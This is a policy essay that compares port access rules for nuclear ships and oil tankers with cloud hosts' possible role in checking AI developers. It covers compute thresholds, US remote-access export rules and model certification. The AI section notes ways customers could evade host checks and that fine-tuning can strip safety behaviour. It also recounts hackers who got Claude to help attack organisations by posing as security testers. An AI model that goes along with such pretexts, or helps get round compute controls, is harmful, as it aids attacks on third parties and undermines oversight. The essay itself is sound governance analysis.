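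Most of the detailed studies presented at Hamburg also found that nuclear power broke even only at speeds well above the cheapest speed for carrying cargo. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so slowing from 30 knots to 24 halves the power and cuts the fuel burned per mile by more than a third. A reactor might have been the cheapest way to travel at 30 knots, but most owners could save more money by going slower.

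A few owners did want such speeds. The American company Sea-Land put eight oil-fired container ships into service in 1972 and 1973, with 120,000 horsepower and a top speed of 33 knots. After the 1973 oil shock they were extremely expensive to run, and Sea-Land sold them to the US Navy in the early 1980s. Higher oil prices therefore strengthened the case for nuclear power by increasing the saving from a reactor on any given fast ship, but weakened it by making owners want slower ships.

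### Why the oil shock brought no orders

*Three questions marine people ask about nuclear power* (1973), an August advertisement in Maritime Reporter, told shipowners that nuclear power was "economically superior" for large, fast ships. The oil embargo began two months later, and the price of oil rose fourfold. If cost had been the only obstacle, that rise should have produced at least a few orders.

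In February 1977, the largest American shipyard signed a preliminary agreement with Globtik Tankers, owned by Ravi Tikkoo, to build up to three nuclear oil tankers at $325 million each, according to Maritime Reporter's *Newport News Signs Letter Of Intent To Build 600,000-DWT Nuclear-Propelled Tankers* (1977). They would have carried oil from the Persian Gulf to terminals off the American coast or in the Caribbean. This route suited nuclear ships because very few governments had to consent to it.

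The yard never built the ships. A firm contract depended on insurance, indemnification, financing and regulatory approval. The parties also expected Congress to reserve part of US imports for American ships, but the House voted down a bill to do this in October 1977. Because several other conditions were also in doubt, the deal is not a clear case of an order that failed over indemnity.

The tanker market was also in a deep slump. An oil industry report, *Zapata Corp. has canceled an order for a 390,000 dwt tanker*, describes an order for a conventional ship at the same yard. Zapata had ordered the $150 million tanker in June 1974, expecting the market to recover by 1979. The ship needed no nuclear licence, indemnity or special port agreement, but Zapata cancelled it before construction began because it would lose less money by cancelling than by trading the ship for a year.

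The best evidence for the access explanation comes from Winall and Esleeck, who had spent five years trying to sell nuclear ships. Winall had worked for Newport News, and Esleeck for Babcock & Wilcox, which was to supply the reactors for Globtik. They wrote that neither company would "issue a single drawing or cut one steel plate" without liability protection like that of the Price-Anderson Act, which covered American power stations. A bill to give private nuclear ships this protection had stalled in Congress because none existed. An owner therefore could not have bought a nuclear ship from these companies, however high the price of oil.

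But Winall and Esleeck had not found such an owner. They admitted there was "no real customer" and thought only a major oil company, or somebody with a firm commitment from one, would be acceptable. They thought agreements like those made for *Savannah* and *Otto Hahn* could solve the problem of port entry fairly simply. That leaves indemnity and the cost of the first ships as the harder obstacles. They complained that American safety rules changed so often that nobody could predict when a yard would deliver a nuclear ship, and they wanted the government to carry that risk.

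They treated the economics as already proven, but their figures covered only fuel. In their example, a nuclear tanker of Globtik's size travels at 19 knots and an oil-fired one at 14.5, so the nuclear ship delivers about a third more oil each year. During the discussion of their paper H. A. Martin, who had worked on a British comparison of ship engines in 1975 and 1976, recalled that nuclear ships cost 30% to 40% more to build, with tankers near the top of that range. The following estimate takes Globtik's price, assumes that the nuclear tanker cost 40% more than an oil-fired one, and charges the owner 10% of the price a year for capital:

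| | Nuclear tanker | Oil-fired tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $325 million | $232 million |
| Oil delivered per year | 3.64 million tonnes | 2.70 million tonnes |
| Capital cost per tonne delivered | $8.93 | $8.60 |
| Fuel cost per tonne delivered | $1.68 | $2.71 |
| Total | $10.61 | $11.31 |

The nuclear ship comes out 70 cents a tonne cheaper, a saving of about $2.5 million a year. That saving would have had to cover its specially trained crew, servicing yard, nuclear insurance and port arrangements. *Savannah*'s training, shore staff and yard alone would have cost nearly $4 million a year at late-1970s prices. One nuclear tanker would probably have lost money, but three sharing those services might have made a profit.

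The advantage also depended on the tanker sailing full and fast all year. In a slump, owners had too little cargo for their existing ships, so being able to deliver a third more oil was worth very little. By the late 1970s, nuclear tankers were close enough to competitive for indemnity to matter, but demand for large tankers had collapsed.

### How restrictions raised the cost

Access and cost partly overlap as causes. Higson concluded that the law on nuclear ships in 1971 was "not suited to free commercial operation". He also listed two economic obstacles, indemnity against a major accident and the high one-off costs of the first commercial ships, and saw no immediate prospect of removing either without government involvement.

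Restrictions did the most financial damage when they kept a ship idle. A reactor is expensive to buy but cheap to fuel, so it earns back its price only while the ship is moving. With oil at $30 a ton, the 30-knot container ship would have saved about $13,500 for each day at sea. If refusals or slow negotiations had cut its time at sea from 70% of the year to 50%, it would have lost 73 days at sea and nearly $1 million in savings a year, while its capital costs stayed the same.

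Refusals could also close the routes on which a nuclear ship had the best chance. Newcott (2023), in *This ship was supposed to usher in an age of nuclear-powered travel*, reports that only Australia, New Zealand and Japan refused *Savannah*. Twenty-six countries admitted the ship, but Higson's most promising route ran between Australia and Europe, and his next suggestion was the Pacific trade. Newcott does not date the refusals or say whether they were formal, so they may not have applied to a later commercial ship. An owner would have had to check whether they did before spending money on one.

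J. Cowley of Britain's Department of Trade made the same point in the discussion of Winall and Esleeck's paper. He thought owners were unlikely to consider a ship that needed long negotiations between governments before it could trade worldwide. E. J. MacNair of the Ministry of Defence compared a nuclear ship that could not enter harbour to Concorde, the supersonic airliner, with few airports allowing it to land.

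High costs also helped keep the restrictions in place, because governments had little reason to remove them for ships that few owners wanted. D. J. Nicholas of Lloyd's Register recalled that designs from the early 1960s needed an order for at least fifteen identical ships to break even. An owner might have risked buying one ship that could enter only a few ports, but fifteen ships required both a large market and dependable access to it.

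In the 1960s, with oil at $10 to $17 a ton, unrestricted entry to every port would not have made nuclear ships competitive. After 1973 the cost gap was much smaller, so removing the restrictions could have made more difference.

### Icebreakers and warships

The Soviet Union's nuclear icebreakers may have succeeded because they worked mainly along its own Arctic coast and rarely needed foreign ports, but also because they did work for which oil is poorly suited. A conventional icebreaker burns a lot of fuel and has to refuel often, which is difficult in the remote Arctic. Marcus and Mirsky (2021), in *The history and future of civilian nuclear power afloat*, note that *Lenin*, the first nuclear icebreaker, once stayed at work for 390 days. It helped more than 3,700 ships through the ice during its career.

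Cost explains better than refused access why other countries did not build nuclear icebreakers. Canada and the United States also had Arctic coasts and could have admitted the ships to their own ports. Canada studied the idea in the 1970s but never built one. In 2021 Russia was still the only country operating civilian nuclear icebreakers. It had more Arctic shipping to support than any other country, and its government was willing to pay for the ships.

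The icebreakers do show how much it matters who can block a ship. According to accounts that Marcus and Mirsky could not fully confirm, *Lenin* had two serious accidents. In 1965 about 60% of the fuel elements in one reactor melted after the cooling water was removed too early. In 1967 a cooling pipe leaked, and the crew broke through the shielding with sledgehammers to find the damage but could not repair it. The Soviet Union replaced the reactors and ran the ship until 1989. Japanese fishermen and local officials could oppose their government, as Soviet citizens at that time could not, so *Mutsu*'s far smaller fault kept it out of useful service for 16 years.

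Nuclear warships needed foreign ports, and many let them in. *Historic survey on nuclear merchant ships* (Freire and de Andrade, 2015) cites a count of about 150 ports in 50 countries that admit American nuclear warships. A warship's government can pay for an accident, and a military alliance often gives the host country a reason to admit the ship.

A briefing for President Ford, the Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Resolution S.J. Res. 248* (1974), reported that Australia, France, New Zealand, Spain and Turkey were refusing some or all American nuclear warships. Several countries wanted a legal promise that the United States would pay for reactor damage without proof of fault. Their own laws required such a guarantee, or they wanted to avoid any dispute, though they did not doubt that the United States could pay. *Savannah* already had a guarantee of this kind, and the briefing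 called it "instrumental" in getting the ship into foreign ports. In December 1974 the United States adopted the same policy for warships.

New Zealand began admitting them again in 1976. The guarantee may have helped, but voters had also elected a new government. Its prime minister, Robert Muldoon, described such visits as an implicit obligation of the American alliance, according to The Press's *Nuclear ship policy* (1976). Protesters met the cruisers *Truxtun* and *Long Beach* when they came that year.

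Another change of government reversed the policy. In February 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer *Buchanan*, as NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand* recounts. The ship burned oil, but New Zealand objected because the United States would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The government had also decided to ban nuclear-powered ships, and a 1987 law made no exception for merchant ships. A promise to pay for an accident could satisfy a government worried about liability, but it would not satisfy voters who did not want the ships at all.

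Warships also show that access alone does not make a reactor worth buying. GAO's *Nuclear or Conventional Power for Surface Combatant Ships* (1977) found that nuclear warships were more capable but cost more, and that navy analysts could not quantify many of the benefits. Navies kept reactors in large aircraft carriers and in submarines, which can stay submerged for months with them. The US Navy's nuclear cruisers had a government responsible for them and a wide choice of ports, but the navy retired them all by 1999, including *Truxtun* and *Long Beach*, largely to avoid the expense of refuelling and overhauling them.

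### A verdict on each ship

*Savannah* stopped because the government no longer wanted to pay for it, and refused access played little part. The president's budget for 1971 proposed laying the ship up, and Marcus and Mirsky link the decision to cuts in the nuclear ship programme as the Vietnam War took more money. *Savannah* was a demonstration ship that was never meant to make a profit, so its losses are poor evidence about a commercial design. The lack of interest from other operators is better evidence.

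*Otto Hahn* is a mixed case. Freire and de Andrade blame limited routes and high running costs, but they also write that the ship had completed its research by 1979. Higson had already called it uneconomic in 1971. After being refitted with a diesel engine, the ship traded until 2009. The new engine made it cheaper to run and also freed it from special port agreements, so we can't tell from the change which mattered more. Nuclear operation would probably have ended either way, because the research was finished.

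*Mutsu* lost most of its working life to the dispute with its home port. But the dispute only delayed the ship's tests, and the operators retired *Mutsu* once they had finished testing.

*Sevmorput* comes closest to a commercial test. Freire and de Andrade call it the only economic success among the four ships, which is hard to reconcile with its subsidised voyages and the years it was laid up for lack of work. Soviet ports reportedly refused it at first, but it worked for decades. Its operator then chose a conventionally fuelled replacement, even though it already had trained crews and a servicing base for its nuclear icebreakers. Cost and weak demand explain that choice better than refused access does.

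Refused access was therefore the main problem for only one of the four ships, and no foreign government was involved in that case. The claim that restrictions "killed" nuclear shipping is too strong. Restrictions more plausibly explain why nobody ordered nuclear ships after 1973, when expensive oil had narrowed the cost gap and American builders would not start work without an indemnity. But those builders had no committed customer, and the market for the ships they wanted to sell was disappearing.

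## Insurance and port rules for oil tankers

Oil tankers depend on ports and insurers, just as nuclear merchant ships did. Since the 1970s, governments have required tankers to show proof of insurance before entering port and, increasingly, to be in acceptable condition. Tankers met these requirements and kept trading, but sanctions on Russia later gave many owners a reason to avoid the requirements.

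### The 1969 convention

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tons of crude oil, much of which reached British and French beaches. Governments responded with the *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* (Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, 1969), adopted in Brussels in November 1969. It resembles the 1962 nuclear convention. The tanker's owner must pay for pollution damage even without proof of fault. The exceptions are narrow and include war, an exceptional natural disaster and sabotage by an outsider.

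The treaty limited the owner's liability to 2,000 gold francs per ton of the ship's size, up to 210 million francs. At the official gold price, this was about $133 a ton and at most $14 million, a seventh of the limit for nuclear ships. Private insurers could cover the full amount, so the treaty needed no state indemnity. The limit did not apply to an owner who was personally at fault.

Any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must have insurance or another guarantee up to the limit. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which can't use the bankruptcy of the owner, often a single-ship company, as a reason not to pay.

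Each member state must also ensure that every such tanker using its ports is insured, "wherever registered". An owner therefore can't avoid the requirement by registering a tanker in a state outside the treaty. The check takes place at the port, and the owner can't change ports without changing customers.

The convention needed eight ratifications, five of them from countries with at least a million gross tons of tankers. This was harder to meet than the nuclear convention's requirement of two ratifications, but many countries had tankers, and the oil convention took effect in 1975. By 1996, 95 countries had ratified it. Governments later raised the limits and created an international fund to compensate victims when the owner's insurance is missing or too small. Companies that receive oil by sea pay for the fund. Iraq recently became the 123rd member of the present fund, according to IOPC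 Funds' *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### A tanker's entry, step by step

Suppose that a tanker is bringing 80,000 tons of crude oil to Rotterdam:

1. The owner insures the ship with a P&I club, which confirms the pollution cover to the flag state.
2. The flag state issues a certificate in a standard form. It names the ship, the owner, the insurer and the dates of cover. The ship carries it, and the flag state keeps a copy.
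3. The ship's agent tells the port when the ship will arrive. Inspectors look up its record in a database that they share with other countries.
4. Officials in port check the certificate. They must treat one from another member state as if their own government had issued it.
5. If the ship has no valid certificate, the port state can keep it out or hold it until the owner arranges cover.
6. If the ship spills oil, the victims know from the certificate which insurer to claim from.

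Britain makes the same demand of ships coming to or from its ports, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Certificate of proof of civil, passenger, other liability insurance*. The two governments have nothing to negotiate before a tanker visits, whereas the same agency asks for 12 months' notice of a nuclear ship.

The system is quick because ports rely on the flag state's work, but this reliance is also its weakness. If a government doubts that the insurer could pay, the treaty gives it only the right to request consultation with the flag state.

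### The American certificate and the clubs' refusal

The United States never joined the convention. In 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 37,000 tons of oil in Alaska, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Under the financial responsibility rules in the U.S. Code, the owners or operators of most ships over 300 gross tons must show that they could pay for a spill up to their liability limit. The Coast Guard issues a certificate of financial responsibility to those who do, and can turn away or detain a ship without one. The government can also seize the ship.

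Owners of larger tankers had to show financial cover of $1,500 per gross ton, including cover for hazardous substances, according to MarineLink's *OPA 90 Update*. For a tanker of 60,000 gross tons, that was $90 million.

The P&I clubs refused to act as guarantors, although they already insured their members against oil spills for up to $500 million each. Claimants could sue a guarantor directly, and the guarantor could not use most of the defences in an ordinary insurance policy. Richard Hobbie ran an American pollution insurer that did give guarantees. He described the danger at a 1996 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility* (1997). An owner might pay $100 or $200 to cover what the owner said was a simple deck barge, and the insurer would owe $10 million if it turned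 out to be an oil barge that had just broken in half.

The clubs also feared that American courts would make them pay more than they had guaranteed. Daniel Sheehan, the Coast Guard official in charge of the certificates, thought the act clearly protected them from this. Congress made the cap on guarantors' liability more explicit in October 1996, but the clubs still did not provide guarantees.

The Coast Guard set a deadline of 28 December 1994 for tankers. UK P&I Club told its members in *Circular 2/95* (1995) that two Bermuda-based schemes had provided the necessary guarantees in time. First Line could guarantee up to $300 million and Shoreline up to $395 million. Both required shipowners to keep their P&I cover, so neither replaced the clubs. First Line's guarantee was not insurance, because the owner had to repay any claim that First Line paid.

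Some schemes needed a letter from the club confirming the member's insurance, and lawyers warned that an American court might treat even this as a guarantee. The West of England club's board still allowed such letters because some members urgently needed to keep trading, according to West P&I's *OPA 90* (1994).

Eighteen months after the deadline, witnesses at the hearing reported no disruption to American oil imports. More than half the tanker fleet relied on the two schemes. The certificates cost shipowners about $70 million a year, compared with the Coast Guard's worst-case figure of $450 million. Winthrop Wyman, whose company brought oil ashore from very large tankers, said Shoreline charged a ship carrying 500,000 barrels up to $12,000 a voyage, or 2.4 cents a barrel, when oil cost nearly $20 a barrel.

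Shipowners still thought this was a waste of money. Chris Horrocks of the International Chamber of Shipping called the certificate a "ticket to trade", because the clubs went on paying for spills as before. He knew of only one case in which a guarantor might have to pay. The cost was also uneven. Wyman's $50 million company paid more than $1 million for certificates in 1995, while a larger rival avoided the charge by insuring itself.

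The witnesses had an interest in lower costs, but their account of who paid for spills was probably right. The certificates' effect on safety is harder to judge. Sheehan said inspectors were finding better-maintained ships, but the same act required double hulls, so the improvement may have had little to do with insurance. First Line did give owners some incentive by charging more for older ships and offering a 15% discount for double-hulled ones.

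In November 1996, Gard and the managers of two other clubs helped set up another separate company to give guarantees (Gard, *US pollution*, 1996). That company and Shoreline's successor were still the main suppliers of these guarantees in 2015 (Steamship Mutual, *US Oil Pollution Certificates of Financial Responsibility Under OPA 1990*, 2015).

The clubs' refusal could have closed American ports to most of the world's tankers, but it didn't because they objected to the form of the guarantee, not the risk of a spill. For nuclear ships, the clubs excluded the risk itself, so a new guarantor would have had no club to pay claims first.

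### Inspections and regional bans

An insurance certificate does not show whether a ship's steering works. The *Amoco Cadiz* lost its steering off Brittany in March 1978, broke up and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Fourteen European states then agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships in their ports, known as port state control, under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982. The memorandum now has 27 members, according to the German authorities' Deutsche Flagge page *History · Mission*. Asia, Latin America and other regions have similar agreements.

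Inspectors arrive unannounced and follow common procedures. They can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it, and they record the result in the shared database, so an owner can't escape a bad record by sending the ship to another country. The German authorities report that the number of ships with many defects fell. They have an interest in saying so because they run the inspections themselves, but their explanation makes sense because an owner earns nothing from a detained ship.

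The region's strongest penalty is a ban from all its ports. German inspectors detained the ship *Arina 1* at Kiel in September 2023. It left in December for an agreed repair yard in Dubai but never called there. Paris MoU's *M/V "ARINA 1"* (2024) announced in January that every port and anchorage in the region would refuse the ship, except those of its own flag state. Breaking an agreement with one port had closed most of Europe to the ship, though it could still trade elsewhere.

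### Tankers outside the system

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments also used tanker insurance to try to limit the price of Russian oil. From that December, Western companies could insure or carry Russian crude only if the buyer paid no more than a set price, initially $60 a barrel. Because the P&I clubs covered most of the world's tankers, governments expected the cap to reduce Russia's income without stopping its exports.

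Many shipowners did without the clubs instead. They bought old tankers, hid who owned them, registered them under little-known or false flags, and used insurers that outsiders could not check. People in the industry call these tankers the shadow fleet. Estimates of its size in 2026 depend on whom one counts:

- A Ship & Bunker article, summarised in FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026), gives about 1,000 tankers, or 15–20% of the world's tanker fleet.
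- Insurance Journal's *European Nations Issue Warning to Russia-Linked Shadow Fleet* (2026) gives around 1,500, including ships that carry Iranian oil.

According to S&P Global data reported by India Seatrade News, more than 800 of just over 1,000 sanctioned ships of all kinds had no confirmed insurance, and their average age was 21 years, eight years above the global average.

In January 2026 European governments warned that they would treat tankers without valid papers as stateless. A warship generally can't board a foreign merchant ship without the flag state's consent, but it can check one that seems to have no nationality. In June the British navy seized the tanker *Smyrtos* in the English Channel, alleging that its Cameroonian flag was false. According to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026), the tracking company Windward found that no falsely flagged tanker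 loaded Russian oil for the next two months.

Tankers kept carrying Russian oil after switching to the Russian flag. The Insider's *More than 100 "shadow fleet" oil tankers have switched to the Russian flag* (2026) reports that the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group, counted 107 tankers that joined Russia's register between January 2025 and June 2026. FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026) cites Lloyd's List figures showing that another 86 shadow-fleet ships followed from July to early October. In September, sanctioned shadow tankers carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude, and Russian warships had begun to escort tankers past Europe, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026). Enforcement has therefore nearly ended one method of evasion, but the trade continues. A Russian flag at least identifies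 a government responsible for the ship, though it does not prove that anyone would pay for a spill.

That risk fell mostly on Oman when the sanctioned tanker *Caroline Bezengi* was wrecked in 2026. The ship was taking about 800,000 barrels of Russian crude to India when an apparent explosion disabled it off Yemen on 8 June. It drifted onto rocks in an Omani nature reserve on 30 June, and by mid-August the slick covered more than 2,000 square kilometres, according to MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026). The Ship & Bunker article puts the clean-up cost at $200 million to $500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, and no insurer came forward. *A sanctioned tanker is rotting off Oman's coast* (Sellers, 2026) reported in August that Oman was paying most of the cost itself.

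Even a sound insurer might not have paid, because nobody is liable under the treaty if an act of war caused the spill, and investigators have not established who or what caused the explosion. Otherwise, liability is currently limited to roughly $75 million for a tanker of this type. The international fund would probably pay for an uninsured shadow-fleet spill, but not for one caused by hostilities, according to Insurance Day's *Oil industry scheme may have to pay for uninsured shadow fleet spill*.

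The fund's director had warned of such an accident for years. In November 2025 the director urged member states to verify insurers and their certificates properly, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* (2025). But the states best placed to check a shadow tanker are those where it loads and unloads, and they want the oil shipped. The countries it passes on the way risk a spill but have much weaker powers over a ship that never enters their ports.

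### Why nuclear ships fared differently

Importing countries needed tankers. If an American port had shut them out, its refineries would soon have run out of crude. The Coast Guard and the shipowners therefore both had strong reasons to settle before the 1994 deadline. A port that refused *Otto Hahn* lost very little, because an oil-fired ship could deliver the same ore.

The tanker trade was also large enough to be worth serving. Shoreline and First Line could expect tens of millions of dollars in their first year, while a company set up to guarantee nuclear merchant ships in 1971 would have had two possible customers. Insurers could price the risk because thousands of tankers had produced a long record of spills, most of them small. Ports could accept a standard certificate because tanker cargoes are much alike, but port states wanted to judge each nuclear ship's reactor for themselves.

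Nuclear shipowners would have found the controls much harder to evade than shadow tanker owners do. The owner of a shadow tanker needs only an ordinary crew, two willing ports and an old ship, which can be bought second-hand from a seller who asks few questions. A nuclear ship needed a reactor, enriched fuel, specially trained engineers and a servicing yard, which only a few companies and governments could supply. When Newport News and Babcock & Wilcox refused to start work without an indemnity, there was no second-hand market to turn to instead.

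## Cloud companies as a checkpoint for AI models

Training the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of scarce, specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies instead of spending billions of dollars to buy their own. This gives cloud companies some leverage over developers, but a cloud company usually knows much less about the models on its machines than a port's experts knew about a visiting ship's reactor.

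### What a host can see

A host collects some information simply to send out bills and keep its machines running:

| Information | What the host knows |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and payment details | Known, though a shell company can conceal the real owner |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Known precisely, because the host charges for them |
| Electricity use and data traffic between chips | Measurable without reading the customer's files |
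| Users' questions and the model's answers | Usually unknown if the customer runs its own model, often visible if the host sells access to the model |
| What the model can do | Unknown unless somebody tests it |
| What the customer wants it for | Only what the customer chooses to tell |

From the electricity and traffic figures, a host can make a good guess at whether a customer is training a model or using a finished one to answer users' questions, which engineers call inference. During training, thousands of chips run close to full load for weeks and constantly exchange data. During inference, demand rises and falls with the time of day, and small groups of chips can work separately. The guess has become harder because much recent training uses reinforcement learning. In this method, the model produces huge numbers of trial answers, which looks like inference, and learns from their scores.

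A host can also estimate how much computing went into a model. In 2023 the US government set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the individual multiplications and additions that training consists of. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip of that period, can perform about 989 trillion a second, and real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. For a run lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

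- 989 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million = 3.4 × 10²¹ operations per chip
- 10²⁶ ÷ (3.4 × 10²¹) = about 29,000 chips

If each chip cost $2 per hour, the customer would pay about $140 million. A customer spending that much would deal with the host's sales staff, so the host would easily notice them.

However, the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold, and the model performed nearly as well as the best of its time. DeepSeek also used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so there was no outside host to notice the training.

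### A check, step by step

Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, made the most detailed case for giving hosts a formal role. They proposed that hosts secure the models on their machines, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers were doing and act against any who broke the rules. They argued that hosts already had most of the information needed to identify large training runs, and could identify them without reading confidential data. Their American example relied on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the technical argument doesn't depend on the order.

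A check along these lines would have five steps:

1. **Identify the customer.** The host confirms the company's name, address and source of payment, and finds out who ultimately owns it.
2. **Flag large use.** The host adds up the computing used by all accounts with the same owner and looks more closely at any total above a threshold.
3. **Ask for evidence.** The customer explains what it is training or running, and provides test results and a description of its security.
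4. **Refuse or suspend.** If the evidence is missing or worrying, the host declines the contract or switches off the machines.
5. **Report.** The host informs a government agency, which can warn other hosts.

The first two steps mostly extend what hosts already do for billing. A customer could avoid the threshold by dividing its work among several hosts, each of which would see only its own part. Only an agency that received reports from every host could add up the total. Dividing a single training run is awkward because the chips must exchange so much data, but Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023.

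The third step is the hardest, because the host needs some way to judge the evidence. The fourth can have limited effect, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and a developer that loses its host can resume elsewhere if it finds enough chips. Suspending a model already in use takes effect at once but cuts off harmless users along with dangerous ones.

A size threshold would also miss most misuse of existing models, because a criminal who rents one server to run a downloaded model looks the same as thousands of ordinary customers.

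### From customer identification to remote-access rules

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making the first, second and fifth steps compulsory for foreign customers. American hosts would have had to verify their customers' identities, keep records of payments and internet addresses, and report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have restricted access by particular people or countries. It had not finalized the proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order, the basis for the reports on AI training. An order from Trump's first term still supported the identity checks.

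Export control, a separate body of law, had largely not covered cloud computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export licensing agency, decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

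In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme for chips. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted in June 2026 that no replacement had followed. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January allowed some chip sales to China, provided that the recipient screened its remote users to keep out prohibited ones. The recipient would check its own customers, far from any American inspector.

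In June two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let hosts voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, said China should not be able to rent what it could not buy. Voluntary reporting would be much weaker than the compulsory reporting proposed in 2024, because hosts have a financial reason not to report paying customers.

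BIS went further with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers chips already abroad if a data centre later starts using them for such customers.

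"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and added up across all the chips. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed above, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the new threshold is far stricter than the one from 2023. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have had nearly three times the threshold performance.

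The rule gives hosts a strong reason to investigate their customers. It requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence", including on indirect owners (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A host that ignores this may have trouble getting more chips. Data centres that already serve such customers on a significant scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

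Customers could apparently still get around the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of five unconnected sites, because it applies only to one data centre or to several linked so closely that they work as a unit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers. The firm also calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote access contestable, which is understandable given the 2009 opinion. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the details.

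The rule's main limitation as a safety measure is that it depends on who the customer is. It would restrict a Chinese company that wanted 1,000 chips to forecast the weather, but not a reckless developer in Paris or Ohio. The rule also removed the abandoned Biden scheme's control on exporting the weights of advanced models. American law now gives hosts abroad a reason to check where a customer's parent company is based, but does not require them to check whether the customer's model is safe.

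### Customers who lost their service

Cloud companies have cut off customers without a law requiring it. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended the social network Parler because of posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about five weeks, then returned with a smaller host. Amazon could find the evidence easily because the posts were public.

Microsoft had a harder time finding out what an Israeli military intelligence unit was doing on its cloud, and journalists found out first. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers. In August *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.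 Microsoft then reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and in September it switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

A company that provides the model itself can see more than a host that only rents out machines. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noticed hackers using its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. It could see the hackers' instructions, which a host generally can't. It banned their accounts as it identified them, and attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. But the hackers had already got some of the work done by telling Claude that they were security professionals testing a client's defences.

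In these cases the companies acted because of what customers had done, not because they judged an AI model too dangerous to run. That judgement would be much harder to defend to a customer who had not yet harmed anyone.

How much a refusal matters also depends on the alternatives. The market researcher Synergy Research Group estimated these worldwide shares of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025:

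| Company | Share |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% |
| Microsoft | 20% |
| Google | 13% |
| All others | 38% |

If the three largest hosts applied the same conditions, many customers would have to accept them. But these figures cover all cloud computing, including company email and shop websites. Specialist hosts such as CoreWeave and Oracle rent out large numbers of AI chips, Chinese developers can use Alibaba or Huawei, and Google, Meta and SpaceX train models in their own data centres. Parler needed only ordinary servers and found a new host within weeks. A developer that needs 29,000 advanced chips would take longer, but other hosts would be eager to win its business.

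### What a host could ask for

A port could ask for a safety assessment that the flag state had approved. A cloud host has no exact equivalent, partly because developers test a model after training it. The host that rents out the training chips can only ask how the developer protects its weights, which tests it plans to run and who can stop a release. The host that later runs the finished model can ask for the test results.

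An outside body can already certify that a developer has a system for managing the risks of AI, under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. In 2021, *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett) found that existing schemes neglected certificates for companies' management processes. It recommended building certificates around things that stay useful as technology changes, such as training for developers, and updating the technical tests more often. This would be practical for a host, which could accept one certificate for several years of contracts. But a developer can have excellent procedures and still build a dangerous model, just as a well-run shipyard can build a ship with a gap in its shielding.

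A certificate for a finished model would need to identify it exactly. It could include a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if anyone alters a single number in it. A host could then check that the file on its machines produces the same code. But developers change their models constantly. Further training on a few thousand examples can remove a model's safety behaviour, and connecting a model to the internet or to a company's payment system changes what it can do without altering the file. Regulators would have to decide which changes require a new test. Nuclear regulators had an easier task, because nobody could modify a ship's reactor remotely in a few hours.

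Cihon and colleagues also describe two ways certification commonly fails: companies display the certificate without really meeting its requirements, or they meet them and the scheme still does not achieve its purpose. Hosts could reduce the first problem by checking that the certified security measures are running on their own machines, but they could do little about the second. If the tests behind a certificate do not measure a model's dangerous abilities, every host that relies on it will make the same mistake.

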